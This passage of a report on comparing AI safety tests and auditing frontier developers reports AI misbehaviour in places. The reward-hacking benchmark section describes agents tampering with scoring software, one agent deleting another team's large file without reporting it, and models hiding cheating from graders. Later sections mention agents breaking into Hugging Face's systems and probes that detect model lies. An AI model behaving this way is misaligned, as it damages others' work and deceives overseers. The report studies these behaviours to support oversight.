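Developers also differ in which risks they assess. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory assesses cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. Only cyber offence and, roughly, AI research match any of the three categories that OpenAI tracks, so a reader concerned about persuasion would find no OpenAI category to compare.

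### How often developers publish the same safety tests

Developers largely use the same tests to advertise their models' abilities. Stanford HAI checked which benchmarks developers had reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers gave results on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

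The table for nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI has only five of its 63 possible entries filled. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks. Only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, so nobody could use the developers' own reports to compare it with a rival on that test.

A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its model. Stanford HAI notes that companies run internal evaluations but rarely disclose them through a common set of tests. The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate the gap, since most of those in the table date from 2024 or earlier and a developer may have moved on to harder ones. Wider use of HarmBench, one of the listed benchmarks, would not help with comparison, because its total score does not measure just one trait. The models in the table are also now old, so it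 cannot show whether reporting has since improved.

Some of the inconsistency between developers is justified. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis, so a universal score could mislead. But Stanford HAI considers measures of how models refuse harmful requests and resist attacks more widely applicable, and developers still vary in whether and how they report them. Outside testing only partly makes up for this, because popular evaluation sites mostly measure reasoning, coding and mathematics. More outside safety testing would be useful because, as Stanford HAI warns, independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

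In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic showed that competitors can test each other's models. OpenAI tested two Claude models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, which is more believable because it went against the company's commercial interest. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse in simulated misuse. Such exchanges are rare, and each company must be willing to let a rival look for faults.

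### Private testing on a shared leaderboard

Even when every developer uses the same test, one may get more chances at it than the others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to produce a ranking that is highly influential in the industry. The ranking measures user preference rather than safety, but any shared safety test could have the same weaknesses.

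Singh and colleagues combined records of two million contests on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The records covered 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately, publish the score they preferred and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

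If chance in the votes typically moved each score by ten points, the best of 27 equally good versions would usually score about 20 points above the average. In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Customers benefit from that part only if the company releases the winning version. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one the public could use.

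The Arena also distributed its data unevenly. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. The organisers also withdrew 205 models without announcing it, and their official list of withdrawn models contained only 47. The Arena calculates scores from who beat whom, so the scores become less reliable when models leave and the remaining ones face different opponents.

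Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena and began the study after one of its models seemed to appear there too rarely. They disclose this interest, and their co-authors include academics from Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Cohere asked the organisers about uneven treatment in November 2024, and the next month the organisers published a policy promising consistent sampling. Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued afterwards.

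"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. A regulator could apply both rules to a common safety test. Companies could still practise privately on similar questions, but they could no longer choose which official results to publish.

### A common form and a common test suite

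The easiest remedy is a common reporting form, such as STREAM, because developers already have most of the information it covers. If they also reported the outcome of every attempt on every task, readers could sometimes recalculate two scores on the same basis. The main drawback for developers is that they would have to disclose some testing methods they would prefer to keep private.

Two companies' results may not be comparable even when a disclosure form shows exactly how their tests differ. If one company tests whether a model can find a software flaw and another tests whether it can break into a network, the results have no common scale, however fully the companies describe their tests.

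A common test suite would provide a basis for comparing developers' results, but developers would first have to agree on which risks to include. Experts would then have to write the tasks, and someone would have to replace them as models improved or answers leaked. Gray Swan and Nvidia are developing 12 more safety benchmarks, partly to expand the open resources for assessing open-weight models. Small developers can easily use public tests, but these are also the most likely to leak into training data.

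The suite would also need rules for running it. If each developer chose its own tools, budget and number of attempts, scores on identical questions would still differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Strict rules can also skew the comparison, because a fixed set of tools may suit one company's model better than another's. A reasonable compromise is to publish one score under standard conditions and another under the conditions the developer believes produce the model's best performance.

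### One tester for every model

A single outside tester can control most of these differences. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, keeps the tasks private and runs each new release on them. In December 2026 its tracker held 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the software that scores its work. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios use 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

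| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking is good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats much more than GPT-6.2 Astra on this kind of work, but weaker evidence about models with similar scores. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scores for Astra and Gemini 4 Neon fall just outside that interval, but they have their own margins of error. A model's developer is also a poor predictor of its score, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

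Two models with the same average over 25 scenarios can behave very differently. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's weakness by not giving it that kind of task, but it would have to monitor the second on every task. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help readers distinguish such cases.

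A cheating rate also doesn't measure severity. In one run, an agent told to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. That counts as one instance of cheating, the same as a harmless trick to pass a software test. A model could also score well because it recognised the test or hid its cheating from the grader.

There is also no overall ranking of safety. InternetUA reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on indirect prompt injection, with a chance of about 2.5% or less of being compromised within 15 attacks. The cheating benchmark covers only 20 of the 78 models, and the tracker covers released models, not the more capable ones developers may be using internally. None of these scores measures the chance of a catastrophe as the state laws define it.

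Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control over the results. It also has a written policy on conflicts of interest. However, Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private tests to developers, including comparisons with competing models. Developers who buy these tests may be better prepared for the public benchmarks, even if Gray Swan never shows them the questions. Keeping tasks private also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the work. A mistake in one tester's grading could distort every model's score, and a second tester would reduce that risk but add to the cost.

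### The case against uniform tests

A uniform test gives developers a target, and a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure (Goodhart's law). When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They argue that such gains can reflect adaptation to the Arena more than general improvement.

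Some adaptation to a safety test is welcome. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that its tracker will start a "race to the top", which would require developers to respond to their scores. Users benefit if a company trains its agents not to tamper with scoring software, but they gain nothing if the agents learn only to recognise Gray Swan's scenarios, even though the score improves just as much. Testing agents on scenarios that developers have not seen can distinguish the two cases, so whoever runs a uniform test has to keep paying for new scenarios.

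Uniform tests can also miss the main danger of an unusual model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, so its underlying abilities matter more than how often the original version refuses harmful requests. A model that controls laboratory equipment needs different tests from one that only answers questions. A developer whose model passes the standard suite may stop looking for risks the suite leaves out, particularly if regulators treat a pass as sufficient.

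These objections count against relying on a common suite alone. A small set of shared tests could measure how well a model resists attacks and whether it cheats on ordinary tasks, which are relevant to most models that act as agents. Each developer would still need its own tests for the dangers specific to its model. None of the three US state laws specifies a test that every developer must run.

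## Planning an audit: criteria, access and depth

An auditor can examine things that published scores don't cover, such as internal records, unreleased models and the reasons for a decision. Before starting, the auditor has to decide which claim to check, what criteria to judge it by, the scope of the audit, what evidence to use and what form the opinion will take. Even a careful audit can mislead if it is badly planned. For example, an auditor who looks only at a company's best-known model may miss a riskier one that its staff use internally.

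### One commitment, step by step

In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and an auditor could check whether it does so on the terms it set. Each report must cover every model that was publicly available on the report's coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, that includes any model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

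| Step | What the auditor decides | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which statement to check | Anthropic published its risk reports on time and left out no model that they had to cover |
| Criteria | What counts as keeping the commitment | The wording in force at the time, with agreed meanings for terms such as "large-scale" |
| Scope | Which models, teams and period to examine | Every model in use on each coverage date, released or internal, over one year |
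| Evidence | What to read and test, and whom to interview | Release records, computing logs, written decisions and interviews with researchers |
| Opinion | What to conclude, and how firmly | Kept, not kept or impossible to tell, with a description of the auditor's access |

Publication dates are public, so anyone can check the timing. To check coverage, the auditor would compare each report with the company's records of which models customers could use on the coverage date. The auditor could start with the sections on coverage dates and unreleased models in the August 2026 report. For internal models, the auditor needs a complete list, preferably built from computing and access logs, because staff drawing up a list for the audit could forget or omit a model. The company should also have a dated explanation of why it included or left out each model.

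The policy's wording could cause more trouble than the records. The duty to cover an internal model depends largely on what Anthropic has "determined", so a company that never assessed a model could argue that it had nothing to report. A good auditor would treat a missing assessment as a finding. The policy also gives no figures for "large-scale" or "significantly", so the auditor and Anthropic should agree on their meaning before anyone examines the logs.

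A clean finding would mean that the reports appeared on schedule and covered the right models, but not that any of those models was safe. The auditor would not have checked whether testers elicited the models' full abilities, whether the safeguards work or whether Anthropic was right to call a risk low. If Anthropic began using a new model internally the day after a coverage date, up to seven months could also pass before the next report described it. The policy requires an earlier analysis, within 30 days, only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

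Anthropic plans separate outside checks of its procedures and its reasoning. About once a year, it will commission a review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". External reviewers will judge the reasoning in a risk report, which they will see with few or no redactions. The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one.

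### Choosing the criteria

Some standards describe how an organisation should manage itself. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It requires an organisation to have policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its processes. Specialist firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI offer audits against standards of this kind. But Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that these firms' expertise is mostly in applications built on foundation models rather than in the models themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a well-organised company could be certified and still release a dangerous model.

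A developer's own safety framework is much more specific about dangerous abilities, but the developer can change it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

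An auditor using Anthropic's current policy would not test the original promise. Anthropic has issued five versions since February, the latest in July, and an earlier version applied until February. An auditor checking the whole of 2026 would therefore have to work out which of the six versions applied to each decision.

A standard based on measured risk would come closest to what the public wants to know. A regulator might, for example, ban the release of any model that makes novices more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a dangerous laboratory task. But this effect is hard to measure. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues was too imprecise for an auditor to determine whether the models it tested were above or below that limit.

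Official standards do not yet supply the criteria for auditing frontier models. The EU AI Act lets providers rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised European standard is available. In the United States, the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the national standards agency, sets no pass mark for frontier models. Illinois requires its auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but Krywko reported in September 2026 that none exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. A private group, the AI Evaluator Forum, has published AEF-1, which covers matters including the evaluator's identity, access and freedom to publish. It helps readers judge the conditions of an evaluation, but not how much danger is acceptable.

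Brundage and colleagues suggest combining criteria from regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own promises, with experts filling the gaps. They would keep the goals fixed and let the methods change, because official standards can take years to update while AI abilities can change within months. This seems the most workable approach for now, provided that the auditor reports compliance separately from the adequacy of the rules, so that readers can see when a company has followed rules the auditor considers too weak.

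### Reviews of safety frameworks

Few companies have promised even a compliance review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published commitments on external audit. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored highest, at 90%, for promising annual outside audits of compliance and seeking expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic scored 75% because its review does not cover whether its safeguards work. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows its framework. The scores measure promises, so they do not show which company has had the most thorough review.

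Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely. Studies in other fields have found that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management. But employees may stay silent for fear of retaliation, or because a delayed release would cost them money. Reviewers can reduce this problem with private interviews and anonymous surveys, though neither helps much if only three people know about a decision.

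A review also creates security risks. A study cited by Homewood and colleagues counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can limit these risks by logging which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviewers may also find weaknesses that the company missed, so the review could improve security overall.

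Vague promises are harder to audit. If a framework says that a company "may" consult outside experts, no evidence could show that the company broke the promise. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditions that trigger an action. A reviewer can also translate the framework into a list of controls, such as "a named executive approved the test results before release", and check each one. This makes the result easier to repeat, but it gives whoever writes the list a large influence on what counts as compliance.

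Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a review, from minimalist to comprehensive. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads documents about how the company intends to govern itself, such as its published policies and organisation charts. In the middle version, an AI evaluation firm joins the accounting firm, and the two read internal reports and interview staff. The comprehensive version adds technical evidence, such as monitoring systems and code. The minimalist version is cheap but would be very unlikely to reveal that a company ignores its own policy. In the Anthropic example, it would confirm the publication dates but reveal almost nothing about internal models.

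### One model or the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor should examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. A developer may have dozens of models, including unreleased versions and ones made for particular customers. Staff can also change the audited model without retraining it, for example by giving it a new software tool or relaxing a filter. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when an agent carries out a harmful plan through a series of harmless-looking steps. A company with a secure public product may still store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

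The auditor would therefore study the models, the computing hardware and how people make decisions. Computing records can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned, and interviews can show that a safety team signs off on releases it has had no time to examine. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

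An auditor with three months and a small team could learn a lot about one model or a little about the whole company. A sensible compromise is for auditors to map the whole company first, then examine the riskiest parts closely and list what they left out. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits can be narrow, as long as their conclusions are equally narrow.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

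A high assurance level does not mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; selected documents and key staff | No glaring problems in the system examined; the auditor relies heavily on the company's word | Minimum for all frontier AI |
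| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; computing and decision records; staff from several teams | Can find negligence and favourable selection of results, but not sophisticated fraud | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Conclusions very likely to be true; would expose most concealment | Greater risks or strong incentives to cut corners, once feasible |
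| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Holds even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat | The highest stakes, possibly including an agreement between the US and China |

The right level depends on what could go wrong. In the Anthropic example, an AAL-1 auditor would have to trust the company's list of internal models. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the list with samples of computing records and would probably notice a careless omission. An auditor would need at least AAL-3 to be fairly sure that the company had not hidden a major training run.

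Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic because that level depends on ways of verifying hardware and computing records that do not yet exist in usable form.

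An audit report at any assurance level should state that level, the scope, the conclusions and the reasons for them, and list anything the auditor excluded or the company refused to show. A finding of "no evidence of dangerous cyber abilities" means much less after three weeks of queries than after a year with full access, and readers need the assurance level to tell the two apart. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

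### The industry's narrower account

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the group's member companies use outside assessors, and explicitly excludes wider auditing and legal compliance checks. It lists three functions for assessors. In confirmation, they repeat the developer's tests, review its methods or examine its argument for safety. In robustness work, they apply their own tests or try to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they supply skills or staff the developer lacks, for example by designing a biological test.

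Confirmation, in which an assessor repeats a test exactly, may catch a scoring error but will also repeat any flaw in the test's design. Robustness work, which uses a different method, may find that flaw, but if the two results disagree, someone still has to work out which is wrong. Supplementation can improve a test, but it is not an independent check, because the outsider helps produce the evidence. A system card that mentions "external experts" should therefore state which of these jobs they did.

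Brundage and colleagues disagree with the Frontier Model Forum most about who should control the work. In the Forum's account, the developer engages assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and gives them "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they find something worrying. The Forum would protect training data and model weights, while an AAL-3 auditor would see both. The Forum also lets the developer's own staff do some of the open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal testing independent enough to reassure outsiders.

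Each side has an interest in the outcome. The Forum represents the companies that would have to open their records, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could be hired to inspect them, including METR and Apollo Research. The Forum's approach suits a narrow technical question, such as whether a developer scored a biology test correctly, because the assessor can specify in advance what information they need to answer it. It is poorly suited to finding omissions, because an auditor who doesn't know that an internal model exists cannot explain why they need information about it.

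### How much access, data and computing power?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the usual assumption that more access is better by comparing the value of access with that of extra data and computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model's internal activity the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it received, and its size, which represented computing power. They ran each combination 64 times and drew curves joining the combinations that performed equally well. Where a curve shows that extra queries make up for less access, an auditor could trade one for the other.

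In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 simple classifiers. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because unequal treatment shows up in a model's outputs if the auditor collects enough of them.

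The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the probability that the probe would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had, so more data could not make up for limited access. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input a further 0.05.

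The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. On average, access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13, while each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A probe scored 0.92 with one layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. A developer unwilling to hand over a whole model might therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of full access by sharing a single layer.

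With the most data and full access, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on the type of lie used in training to 0.67 on new types, and extra data often made the result worse. An auditor with excellent access and a detector that looks nearly perfect could therefore still miss the kind of deception that matters. Testing the detector on types of lie not used in training is at least as important as negotiating for access to another layer.

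The exact numbers should not go into a regulation. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers, and the lies in the main test came from models that researchers had told to deceive. The curves also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which probably makes every combination look somewhat better than it would in practice. Goyal and colleagues present the method as one that others can apply to new tasks. Their main recommendation, that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for a stated purpose, is sound. None of the three would settle the Anthropic example, which depends on documents and people.

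The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, so giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. That is an exaggeration, since a good search tool can find a lot in a million documents, but documents rarely record the tests that someone decided not to run.

### Auditors and the pace of releases

No type of firm has all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for experience of compliance reviews and poorly for knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR have the opposite strengths. An accounting firm and an evaluation organisation could work together, but employees may then be unsure who is responsible for what. Each firm could also blame the other for a missed problem. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole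 report.

Chiodo argues for a stricter standard, under which an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. A company-wide audit might then need specialists in model training, security, biology and several other fields, many of whom already work for developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors, since they have many of the necessary technical skills and could benefit from the income. Brundage and colleagues also want funders to pay for regular measurements of audit capacity, which would help lawmakers avoid requiring more audits than competent people can perform.

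Finding enough auditors is probably harder than paying for them. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in May 2025. At $1 million each, yearly AAL-2 audits of all 12 would cost $12 million a year, a trivial sum for the industry. But if each audit occupied ten specialists for six months, the audits would take 60 person-years, in a field where a few organisations do most of the serious testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) shows how quickly one company can use up that supply. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access like that of an employee, is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations.

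The pace of releases makes the shortage worse. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 about three weeks after Mythos 5.1, while an AAL-2 audit takes months. An auditor who started over with each model would always be reporting on an old one. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company at a pace that matches how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in the deployed system. A finding would lapse when the conditions it depended on no longer held.

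This would let auditors reuse what they already know about a company instead of investigating its management again for each new model. It also requires a rule for deciding which changes invalidate a finding, and the field has not agreed on one. Findings would expire quickly if every filter adjustment invalidated them, but if only a new model did, a developer could give an old model dangerous new tools and keep its clean report.

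Audit teams that already work inside a company should be able to respond fastest to a release or an incident, because they know its systems and staff. Auditors who arrive afterwards have much less to work with. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved.

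## Keeping the auditor independent

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can learn far more than one who reads its published reports, but usually needs the company's permission to stay. An auditor who meets the Illinois rules on fees and financial interests may still need the developer's goodwill for next year's contract, access, permission to publish or a future job.

### How auditors come to depend on developers

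An auditor paid a flat fee still has a reason to please the developer if it hopes to be hired again. Many organisations that assess AI are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The pressure increases when developers choose their own auditors, because they can ask several firms how they would treat an awkward case and hire the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

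An auditor's other business can threaten its independence more than the audit fee does. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside organisation whose staff work inside the AI developer with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a report that drove customers away could cost it more than the evaluation contract is worth. That doesn't mean Faculty would soften a finding, but readers of its reports should know how much Accenture earns from deploying Anthropic's models.

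A developer can also withhold access, even from a government. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Companies can have ordinary reasons to refuse, such as limited staff time, so an evaluator that loses access after a harsh report will struggle to prove that the company was retaliating.

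Control over publication became a public dispute in October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Both companies worried about trade secrets, especially that reviewers working inside one company might take them to a rival. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes two safeguards under discussion: company staff would watch the review teams, and reviewers could not work at two companies at once. Having staff watch could make employees less willing to talk, while limiting reviewers to one company at a time would protect secrets but leave each reviewer dependent on a single client.

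Finally, people move between auditors and developers. An auditor who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it, and one who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it or have friends there. But these people also often know best where to look for problems. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, and in *The Launch of AVERI* he hopes that the organisation will benefit from that experience. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Long periods would further reduce the small number of people available to do the work, so it may be better to start by banning auditors from assessing a recent employer or negotiating for a job with a current client.

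### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and could keep the contract for five years, earning $10 million in total. If an adverse report reduces the chance of keeping the client by 40 percentage points, an honest auditor expects to lose $4 million. Now suppose that a regulator catches 5% of false reports. A penalty *P* costs a dishonest auditor 0.05 × *P* on average, so it outweighs the lost fees only if:

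*P* > $4 million ÷ 0.05 = $80 million

That fine is eight times what the auditor would earn from the whole contract. A small firm could not pay it, and raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay adds little deterrence.

Other business with the developer makes the problem worse. If the auditor also sold the developer $10 million of consulting a year and might lose it in the same way, an adverse report would cost the auditor an expected $24 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $480 million to deter a false one. Better detection helps much more than a larger fine. If the regulator caught 20% of false reports, a penalty above $20 million would be enough in the original example. If a regulator assigned the auditor and an adverse report had no effect on later assignments, the auditor would lose no fees by reporting honestly.

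The calculation leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest. It also leaves out the auditor's reputation with other clients, which could make the auditor stricter or more lenient. The public wants a strict auditor, but developers who choose their own may prefer a lenient one. The calculation also assumes that an auditor knows when a report is false. Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, and a fine does little to correct a bias the auditor hasn't noticed.

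### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives makes audits more honest comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

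Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant. When independent engineers measured particulates at the same plants, 59% of their readings were above the limit.

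The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings by repeating them on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

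| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, but the fall was still 19 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that did and did not file. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants in the new one, so the false reports came largely from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms. Even in the new system, auditors reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit, as the table shows.

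Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator did enforce such penalties, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but they also argue that each change depends on the others. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win auditors work. A regulator that copied only the random assignment should therefore not expect an 80% improvement.

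### What would carry over to AI

Developers of frontier models choose and pay their auditors, as the Gujarat plants did, and a regulator could change both arrangements without settling any scientific question about AI. It could also use back-checks. If an auditor had checked 100 of a developer's commitments, a second team could recheck 20 at random. If the first auditor had misreported five of the 100, the second team would have a 68% chance of examining at least one of them. At that rate of detection, a penalty of about $6 million would outweigh the $4 million in lost fees. The second team would need the same access as the first and would have to do its checks before the records or the model changed.

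Paying auditors for accuracy would be much harder to copy, because it requires a right answer to check against. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and a regulator that paid them to agree would encourage them to avoid conclusions the other might not share. Accuracy pay could work for a compliance audit, where a second team can establish whether the developer ran a promised test, but it would be poorly suited to judgements about catastrophic risk.

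Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more volunteered than the researchers could use. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Drawing at random from all auditors might send biology specialists to inspect a company's computer security. A regulator could instead keep a short list of auditors for each subject and choose from it at random, leaving out any with a conflict of interest.

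The Gujarat plants had a strong reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator punished the worst polluters. An AI developer may respond less, because the maximum fines under the US state laws are small for a company of its size. More honest reports would still inform customers and the public, but the experiment does not show that they would make developers safer.

### Financial auditing after Enron

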